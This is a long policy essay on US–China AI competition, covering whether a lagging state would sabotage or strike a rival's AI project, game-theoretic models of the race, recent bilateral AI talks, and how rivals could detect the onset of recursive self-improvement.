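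Such a threat also has to come with a believable promise not to attack a state that passes inspection. Suppose a state with nothing to hide faces a 30 percent risk of attack if it refuses inspection. On the scale used earlier, it would lose 0.4 from an attack and 0.05 from revealing secrets to inspectors. If passing the inspection cuts the risk to 5 percent, its expected loss from attack falls by 0.1, which is more than it loses in secrets, so it lets the inspectors in. If it thinks the rival might use the inspectors' findings to choose targets, so that the risk falls only to 20 percent, its expected loss from attack falls by just 0.04, and it keeps them out.

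Threats make it more dangerous for a state to refuse inspection, but they can also destroy the trust that inspection needs by making the state doubt that compliance will keep it safe. Agreeing beforehand on what inspectors may see and what counts as a violation would ease that doubt. Inspections can also begin without threats if each country values seeing its rival's data centres more than keeping the secrets it would reveal.

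Threats therefore don't have to come first, and Barnett and Scher's point about secrecy suggests that threats may not work until there is some openness. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case on the most intrusive inspections, which governments may well refuse unless they are afraid. But a government could be afraid of the technology itself rather than of threats, for example if it expected to lose control of its own AI.

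### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in May 2026, and their governments took their first practical steps in September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in New York but kept American controls on chip exports out of the talks. Later that week, during Xi's state visit, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

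The White House named this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name does not limit it to superintelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and that the Chinese version of the text simply says AI.

Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a November speech. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and either could quickly warn the other about a serious incident. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

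The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic safety guardrails, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and so weaker evidence than the statements both governments issued in September. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how powerful an AI either country may build.

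These steps suggest that a shared worry about accidents can start a dialogue without threats of sabotage. They resemble the measures to build confidence and transparency that Scher and colleagues propose as the first stage of their treaty. An alert channel could also keep a government from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. But the channel depends on each government reporting its own failures, and neither has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres.

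Chips are likely to be the hardest part of any stronger agreement. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the move to test the improved relations. The draft treaty would have the two countries track the world's AI chips together and keep them from states that refused to join, whereas the United States now uses export controls mainly to hold China back.

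## Would a rival conclude that it must strike?

All the policies described so far respond to the fear that a government falling behind in AI would attack the leader. Whether it would attack depends partly on how much it expects to lose and how likely it thinks the leader is to succeed. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, who rated a war over AGI unlikely in their RAND study, also identified the beliefs that would make one more likely.

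### When states attack early

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of their RAND report, assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask what it would do to relations between states. In their view, a state is most likely to attack early when it expects a large shift in power that would leave it exposed to a hostile rival. It must also think that force is a cost-effective way to prevent its decline. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they use, which apply to AGI roughly as follows:

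- The character of the shift in power. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a lagging state has time to catch up. Recursive self-improvement could change the military balance before it had adjusted.
- How well preventive action would work. An attack looks more promising if AGI depends on a few critical data centres.
- What preventive action would cost. The largest potential cost is a wider war.
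- Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes extreme demands from a stronger rival as well as war.

The first three closely match the decision rule from the first section. The fourth explains why a large gap in power is not enough to cause an attack. The United States could overrun Canada, but Canada doesn't prepare preventive strikes, because it doesn't expect an invasion. China and the United States trust each other far less than Canada and the United States do.

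Burdette and Demelash conclude that the risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Even then, leaders would have to believe that force could stop the shift in power without starting a general war that might destroy them. Few leaders could be confident of that when attacking a nuclear power, which is a strong reason to expect restraint.

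The RAND report *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* rated an attack to keep a monopoly on AGI as more likely than an attack to prevent one. Perhaps this is because a state with AGI already knows what AGI can do and may have new means of attack, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast. But if the holder of a monopoly might attack to keep it, a state that is behind has more reason to stop the monopoly from forming.

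The low estimate concerns war, and much of the sabotage that MAIM involves would fall well short of war. Burdette and Demelash could therefore be right even if states often covertly interfered with each other's projects.

Clark concludes from the study that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could give them the beliefs that make an attack most likely, even though informing them seems sensible. Keeping them ignorant is also dangerous, since they might learn the truth suddenly, in a crisis.

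### Reasons to expect domination

A rival might fear domination because an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into years. Delaney adds that chip production and algorithms can still improve by many factors of ten, so even a first recursion could go very far. The leader could use its AI to interfere with rival AI projects while it built up its economy, industry and finally its armed forces. It might also invent "wonder weapons" that others could not defend against.

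China might not notice in time if the recursion took only weeks, and could probably keep up if it took decades. Delaney thinks China is most likely to have both a reason and the time to respond if the recursion takes months to years.

Sarah Kreps argues in her volume with colleagues that faster AGI development could improve stability, because governments are most likely to miscalculate in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. But shortening that period helps only if neither side is left powerless against the other when AGI arrives.

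The most serious loss would be the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes this possibility seriously, and notes that military planners have long considered a "counterforce" attack, in which a superpower uses its nuclear weapons to cripple the other side's. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI predicts that countries that expect AGI to take away their deterrent will adopt high-risk strategies to keep it. On this view, fear of losing the deterrent could cause a crisis even if AGI never took it away.

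### Reasons to doubt it

Disarming a nuclear power is extremely difficult, because even a small failure rate would ruin the attempt. If a country had 500 warheads and an attacker disabled 95 percent of them, 25 would remain. Delaney points out that a country can protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by disconnecting them from outside networks. Even an exotic method, such as using tiny drones to set off explosives that jam missile launchers, would probably miss dozens of warheads. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at the same time.

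A state with a decisive strategic advantage might still choose not to use it. Delaney distinguishes being able to win from being able to win while losing almost nothing. A confrontation with China could divert resources from the leading state's rapid growth, end profitable trade and leave its cities at some risk. But China could not rely on such restraint. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, and that most countries put their sovereignty above everything else.

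The leader may also never get far enough ahead to provoke an attack. If China stayed only months behind, or could steal model weights even late in recursive self-improvement, it would have little need to attack, and an attack could destroy the models China hoped to copy. But a stolen model needs chips to run on. If the United States had ten times as many chips for AI research as China, the same model could do roughly ten times as much work there, so the United States would keep a large advantage even if theft narrowed the gap in knowledge.

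The advantage might also take a long time to become useful. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would change relations between the United States and China. It finds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A government would have to apply AGI to particular tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply or better than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable.

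CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. Some of these could weaken the country that builds AGI. A government that lost control of its AI, or faced unrest as AI replaced workers, might be less able to dominate other countries. RAND's July 2026 paper treats national competition in AI as five races, and the race to develop AGI is only one of them. Others concern military use and adoption across the economy. Damage from accidents and misuse would also offset some of what a country gains.

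If an AI lead turns into military power slowly, that should reassure a rival most about physical weapons. An AI might design a better missile interceptor in a week, but factories could need years to build enough of them, and a rival could watch them do it. A new cyber weapon or propaganda campaign would need no factory, so a country with well-protected nuclear forces could more realistically fear growing vulnerability to coercion and interference than conquest. That vulnerability is serious enough to justify some covert sabotage, but it is a much weaker justification for a missile strike.

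### What China seems to expect

These arguments affect the risk of attack only if the leaders who would order one believe them. CNAS considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the policy is a messy, still developing mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it "is not the North Star" for China's AI community as it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be.

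Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Even with good espionage, China's leaders could know exactly what an American laboratory was doing and still misjudge what it would lead to, because predicting a new technology's effects is harder than observing its current state.

This scepticism makes an attack less likely for now, but it could make a later crisis worse. A government that dismissed AGI for years and then changed its mind might find itself far behind, with little time to negotiate or catch up. Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow greatly as AI advances. Even then, current practice may restrain China. States already accept cyberattacks as a normal part of rivalry, but missile strikes on civilian AI projects would be a radical break. Delaney thinks they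 would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

A frightened government would also have choices besides attacking or giving in. It could cut corners to speed up its own work. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* warns that fear of losing could lead a country to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI to stop its rival from going first. It could also steal the technology. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to do this if China builds AGI first. Or it could look for leverage elsewhere, as Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* expects a "cornered China" to do in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

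An attack has to be better than doing nothing and better than all of these options. In the first section's example, sabotage brought the rival a net gain of 0.04. If theft would reduce its expected loss by 0.1 but cause new losses of 0.03, the net gain would be 0.07, and the rival should steal the technology instead. The alternatives make an attack on data centres less likely, but a confrontation over Taiwan could be at least as dangerous as the attack it replaced.

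### Models in which sabotage wins

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China. The first model is a prisoner's dilemma played once. The two countries would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, because each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does.

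A prisoner's dilemma requires a particular order of payoffs. Each country does best if it sabotages a rival that leaves it alone. It prefers mutual cooperation to mutual sabotage, and it does worst if it holds back while the rival sabotages it.

Concern for relative power is enough to make a country rank one-sided sabotage above the cooperation that produces the most growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gains 10 units of growth if nobody interferes, and that sabotage takes 4 units from the victim and 1 from the attacker. A government that cared only about its own growth would never attack, because it would lose 1 unit and gain nothing. But if it counts every unit of its rival's growth as a loss of half a unit to itself, the victim's loss of 4 units is worth 2 to it, more than the 1 it loses by attacking. Its payoffs are then as follows.

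| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Government cooperates | 5 | 1.5 |
| Government sabotages | 6 | 2.5 |

Sabotage is better in both columns, although both countries prefer 5 each to 2.5 each. If the cost of sabotage rose above 2, perhaps because the victim would retaliate, neither country would attack. The outcome therefore depends on how much governments care about relative power and how much they fear retaliation.

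Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes to the model, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. Repeated play often helps players cooperate because each can punish the other later, but a country that won the race outright could take away its rival's power to punish. In the final version, Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation to limit the technology's spread.

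An earlier RAND model leaves out sabotage. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with fewer precautions. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B. Countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of rushing. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

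In this model B is always positive, because the country that loses the race can still adopt the winner's technology. A country that expects to be better off than today even if it loses may want to race, but it has little reason to risk a war. Someone who expects the winner to dominate everyone else would set B to a large negative number. The motive for a preventive attack comes from that assumption about what happens to the loser. Analysts can use a game to work out the assumption's consequences, but not to test whether it is true.

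*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives another example of how much the choice of payoffs matters. If building nuclear weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that builds them first can take 2 from its opponent, then both countries build them. Deciding whether to use the weapons may be a different game, called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Either mutual restraint or mutual attack can then last. The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the AI race also make it a stag hunt. A government that believed it was in a stag hunt would want reassurance that its rival would hold back, whereas a government in Root's first game would attack even if it were certain that its rival would not.

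### What people do in exercises

RAND has also asked people to play out AGI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advise the US president. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

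Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

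This fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about beliefs, but it doesn't prove the beliefs caused the recommendations. The participants weren't randomly assigned their views, and someone who already distrusted China might be more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favour a tough response. "Aggressive" also covers much more than sabotage. The participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage was real and would last, which suggests officials might have to act before they knew the answer.

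The exercises also differ greatly from a real decision. Rich Girven of RAND describes them as two-hour role-plays meant to prepare people for a crisis rather than predict one. By late 2025, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with about 13 people per session. Participants face no real consequences if they recommend a dangerous step, while a president would risk losing cities and would have weeks of advice. Two Moonshots also tests Americans' reactions to a Chinese programme, which may be a poor guide to how Chinese leaders would react to an American one.

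An older game, Intelligence Rising, typically has four teams that represent governments and other leading actors in the AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Players can therefore find an attack reasonable once they accept the game's assumptions about how powerful AI will become. But the game is weak evidence of how often real governments would attack, because they may not accept those assumptions.

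### What declaring a bid changes

None of these games isolates the effect of declaring a bid. To do that, a designer would have to give two groups of players the same technology and let only one group hear a rival announce that it meant to dominate. Two Moonshots comes close. Predd and colleagues say that its players learned of China's programme from intelligence reports, while Girven says that China announced it, but neither reports comparing a secret programme with a public one.

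The effect therefore has to come from reasoning about what a declaration tells a rival. Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt:

- that AI could give any country a decisive strategic advantage
- that the United States is on track to get one
- that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival

As the first section explained, a declaration can make a rival think that the bid is more likely to succeed and that its purpose is dominance, even though it is not evidence of whether such an advantage is possible.

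The table below gives invented estimates of the chances of three conditions for a rival in five situations. Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The rival would lose everything if all three held, and sabotage has an even chance of working, so the benefit of sabotage is half the chance that all three hold.

| What the rival sees | An advantage is possible | The bidder will get it | The bidder will threaten the rival's survival | All three | Benefit of sabotage |
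|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial progress | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| A declared bid | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| A secret bid that it has discovered | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| A recursion, with nothing declared | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| A recursion and a declared bid | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Suppose a covert operation is worthwhile for the rival only if the benefit of sabotage exceeds 0.05, and a missile strike only if it exceeds 0.2. Ordinary commercial progress justifies neither. Declaring a bid triples the benefit, even if the technology has not changed, and so justifies the covert operation. A recursion that nobody has described as a bid has a slightly larger effect. Only a recursion combined with a declared bid justifies the missile strike. If these estimates are roughly right, a declaration early in the race mostly risks covert interference,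 but it becomes much more dangerous once the rival can see that the technology may deliver what the bidder promised.

A secret bid looks like ordinary commercial progress until the rival discovers it. It then looks worse than an open one, because the rival will ask why the bidder hid it and what else it may be hiding. Secrecy is therefore attractive only if it is likely to last. Delaney observes that if China would probably attack and the United States would probably back down, the best American strategy might be "to not (visibly) race". But Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the United States could hide a crash programme.

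A government could also say nothing and leave the work to private companies, but a rival might still see their work as the state's. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers who discussed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any human, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. They had some reason to, since American companies do supply the US government. By 2025 the Pentagon had made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. If Chinese leaders think the same way, a commercial recursion would alarm them even if no American official had spoken of dominance.

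Promises of restraint are subject to the commitment problem. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. A promise to win the race is easier to believe because the president makes it to voters, who may punish a slowdown. Declaring an intent to win could therefore do harm that later reassurance would not undo, and could make a rival less hopeful about negotiating.

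But leaders and their aims change. Patell and Guest note that a rival may trust a government's present intentions and still fear what it would want once it could achieve dominance. A Chinese planner who thinks this way will watch American capabilities whatever the current president says. Assurances should then matter less as the technology becomes more powerful, and the gap between the last two rows of the table would shrink.

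Since 2024, China seems to have responded more to American actions than to American rhetoric. American executives and a congressional commission have called openly for victory in AI, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership, yet the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI in 2026. Rhodium Group describes a spiral in which American technology controls lead to Chinese retaliation and then to harsher controls. This evidence is limited because nobody had yet combined a declared bid with a full recursion, and because successful covert sabotage might never become public.

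Talk of a race with China can still lead to action. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, which argues that such talk misrepresents China's priorities and has distorted the debate in both countries. If it helps win money for a larger American programme or support for tighter export controls, Chinese leaders will see the results even if they ignored the speeches. A government that wanted the money without adding to the alarm could request it for research, security or economic growth, and not claim that it intends to dominate its rivals.

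## Could a rival tell when to act?

A government that feared American superintelligence enough to attack would still have to decide when to do it. It would need to set a red line and know when the United States had crossed it. Nuclear powers face a much easier version of this problem.

### Why AI progress has no launch

A country can tolerate its enemy's nuclear missiles for decades, but once they are launched, it knows it must respond. Wildeford and Delaney add that for states not officially recognized as nuclear powers, the red line comes earlier, when they build a bomb, and is also fairly clear.

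AI development has no comparable event. A company might give its researchers a programming assistant, then let it run tests overnight, then let it fix the faults it finds. Later the AI proposes experiments for people to approve, and eventually people check only the expensive ones. Each change goes slightly further than the last, and a company with no wish to dominate anyone would make the same changes to save money. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis calls this "salami slicing" and compares it with Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor can also advance in steps that never quite justify a response.

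The first section's example helps to explain why slicing works. With the values used there, a missile strike becomes worthwhile once the rival puts the bid's chance of success above 0.5. If its estimate rises by two percentage points a month, a strike when it reaches 0.52 is better than doing nothing by only 0.008. Few leaders would confront a nuclear power for so small a gain when they could wait another month and learn more. They could repeat this reasoning every month until the project was finished or too well defended to stop. An enemy missile launch doesn't allow such delay, because it turns a remote danger into a near-certain one within minutes.

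A rival could instead draw its line at a particular ability, but Abecassis doubts that this would work. Developers improve their models in broad ways, so a model they train to be the best programmer will probably also be better at AI research. They often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding software flaws, and a foreign government would have to judge this from a distance. Developers can also extend a model's abilities well after its main training by tuning it further and connecting it to tools.

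### What outsiders can see

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks the "observability problem" is the critical weakness of MAIM. He argues in AI Frontiers that sabotage can deter bids only if each country can follow the other's progress well enough to tell a bid from ordinary work.

Outsiders can most easily watch computing power, chips and data centres. Arnold thinks these are worth tracking but don't reliably measure progress, which also depends on new algorithms, new model designs and better ways of learning from data, none of which a satellite can photograph. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors used. Arnold cites a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that American intelligence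 agencies had not warned them. He wants analysts to track researchers and energy use too, but doubts that even a complete list of indicators would be enough.

The number of laboratories also makes a rival's progress harder to track. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States working on frontier models, some spread over several sites, and there are more in Europe. China can probably monitor its rivals more easily than the United States can, because security at Western laboratories is lax while the Chinese state can watch its own citizens closely for signs of spying. Chinese companies do publish many of their models, which anyone can then examine, but a MAIM regime might still be more prone to error if China were ahead and the United States had to judge when to act.

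Rivals can also learn little about unpublished models from published ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies have internal models far stronger than those they offer the public, and that many employees doubt the companies can ever release them safely. A foreign analyst who tested every public American model would therefore be studying systems that their makers had already surpassed. If the companies permanently withheld their best models, releases would stop being a guide to progress. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios, so rivals can learn that such models exist, but they would still not know whether people or the models were choosing the next experiments.

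Spies might learn how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, but Arnold warns that spying could itself raise tensions. A spy with that access can probably also steal the laboratory's methods, so the victim cannot tell monitoring from theft. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower, while companies looking for investors have reason to make theirs look faster. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems will eventually help with inspections, but Arnold points out that such tools might arrive only after AI has passed the thresholds that matter.

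Even invited outsiders with good access have found the evidence hard to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined private data on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public version of the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

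A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information. It might recruit a few engineers and ask how much AI was helping them, but their answers might be unreliable. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of people using the company's models was weak evidence, partly because respondents find it hard to make such estimates accurately.

### Missed bids and false alarms

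Arnold expects poor visibility to cause two opposite mistakes. American spies might fail to notice that China had adopted a powerful new model design, and the United States would do nothing until China had superintelligence. Or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States would then sabotage a harmless project and might provoke retaliation.

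Without better information, analysts can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid that will succeed if nobody stops it. The table compares two standards of evidence for raising an alarm, using invented figures and the same missile strike as before.

| | Loose standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing the real bid | 90% | 60% |
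| Chance of flagging each harmless project | 10% | 2% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 61% |
| Expected benefit of a missile strike after an alarm | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Under the strict standard, an alarm is reliable enough to justify a strike that carries a loss of 0.2 for the rival. Yet the rival would miss the real bid 40 percent of the time, and about 39 percent of its alarms would be false. Under the loose standard, an alarm would justify a covert operation with a one-in-five chance of working, but not a missile strike. The operation's expected benefit would be about 0.05, which exceeds the rival's loss of 0.02. Roughly two-thirds of those operations would hit harmless projects. Poor visibility may therefore be more likely to cause frequent small attacks on the wrong targets than a mistaken missile strike.

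Arnold also fears a "preemptive spiral", in which each government might attack first because it thinks its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence and will attack. This could start a conflict even if neither country was near superintelligence. The scenario is less convincing than the simple false alarm, because attacking first helps only if it removes the rival's ability to strike back at the project. Neither the United States nor China could count on doing that to the other.

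Governments can come close to using force on the basis of bad information even when the facts are easier to check than those about a rival's AI project. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and officials found the mistake only shortly before the operation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, relied on anonymous sources. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the intelligence report.

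Someone did catch the error, but errors about a ship's cargo are easier to catch because a boarding party can inspect it. Soldiers who reached a data centre could not learn what it was for by looking at the machines.

### How much warning a recursion would give

Abecassis objects that an intelligence recursion, the red line Hendrycks suggests, might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take "too fast" to mean days to weeks. Abecassis also worries that permitted work is very similar to forbidden work. A company might use AI systems to write ordinary software, then redirect them to research that soon produced a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal.

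Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. If acting at that stage still proved too late, they say, the openness that MAIM encourages could help states agree on earlier thresholds.

In the earlier example based on Barnett and Scher's condition, a rival needed six months to detect and disable a project, or three with inspections. If a recursion took a year, the rival could stop it with or without inspections. If it took two weeks, inspections would not help, and the rival would have to attack before the recursion began. If it took four months, which is still within "months to years", a rival with inspectors could stop it, but one that relied on spies would be too late.

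The evidence from 2026 concerns only the approach to recursive self-improvement. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that the assessment was not a controlled experiment and that the gains might not extend to research with vaguer goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

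At twice the old pace, a decade of progress still takes five years, which is much slower than the tenfold speedup that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. The acceleration has so far been gradual enough for outsiders to hear about it as it happened. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja on warning time, since rivals have longer to respond to a gradual change, but it also makes the red line harder to find. If a laboratory switched from human to automated research overnight, rivals could name the date on which the recursion began. The more gradual the switch, the less obvious it is what they should respond to.

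### Where the line would fall in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives unusually detailed figures on this gradual change, estimating how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Results also varied widely by type of work, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

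Suppose a rival announced that it would not tolerate a company whose agents could do half of the company's research tasks unaided. OpenAI has already passed the halfway mark for monitoring training runs, but remains far below it for code that runs finished models. If the recent trend continued, OpenAI would reach the mark about five weeks after the October figure for two-to-four-hour tasks, and about five months after it for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rival would have to specify which kind of task it meant and then find out the company's figure for it.

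The figures reflect the choice of tasks as well as the AI's ability. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. A company could therefore move above or below such a threshold by giving its agents different work.

Other measures have similar problems. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It can't be compared with OpenAI's success rate, so a foreign government couldn't use the two figures to judge one company against the other.

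A line based on the pace of research would be closer to what rivals fear, but Anthropic's reports show how easily a number near the line can be disputed. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private version was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The company had set that threshold itself and METR had seen its private data, yet they could not be sure whether the models had crossed it.

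Hendrycks and colleagues avoid these percentages by defining a recursion as fully autonomous research. OpenAI had not reached that point in the autumn of 2026. Its researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

Full autonomy is a clearer line, but it may come too late. Let a be the share of research work that AI does, and suppose that the AI's share takes almost no time while people do the rest as slowly as before. Research then goes faster by a factor of

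1 / (1 − a)

If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, which is the speedup in Hendrycks and colleagues' argument. A laboratory could therefore reach that speed while people still did a tenth of the work, and say truthfully that it had not begun a recursion. Chip shortages and slow experiments would reduce these speedups, and OpenAI's success rates do not measure the share of the work AI does. But the formula shows that most of the acceleration comes near the end. Going from 50 to 60 percent raises the speed only from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while going from 80 to 90 percent raises it from 5 to 10. A rival would therefore need its most accurate intelligence about the final stage of automation.

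### Whether the line needs to be precise

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics ask for too much precision. They recommend using exact red lines, deliberate vagueness and continuing talks to influence a rival's behaviour. Their main example, which Wildeford and Delaney also cite, is the American threat of a nuclear response to cyberattacks. American generals have not said how destructive an attack would have to be, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the country's power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laws often constrain people despite using loose terms such as "reasonable". They accept that a red line can be too vague, for example a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI".

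A vague red line can deter salami slicing. If a bidder knows exactly where the line is, it can safely advance to just short of it. If it doesn't know, even small steps carry some risk, and the risk adds up. Ten steps that each have a 5 percent chance of provoking an attack have about a 40 percent chance of provoking at least one. A cautious government might stop after two or three steps.

The cyber example is weaker than it looks. A power failure is obvious, so rivals are unsure only how severe an attack must be to bring nuclear retaliation. With AI, the state making the threat might also be unsure whether the forbidden act had happened. Few governments would gain much by blacking out American cities in peacetime, so the grid might have survived without any nuclear threat, but a government that builds superintelligence first may expect to gain a great deal. A court can settle disagreements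 about what is "reasonable", but the United States and China have no court that could decide whether a laboratory had gone too far.

Vague threats would also have to influence the people who decide how much AI research to automate. In the United States, those people are managers at private companies, who make these decisions from week to week and may never consider what China will tolerate. A Chinese warning would restrain them only if the US government took it seriously and turned it into rules, which would have to be more precise than the warning.

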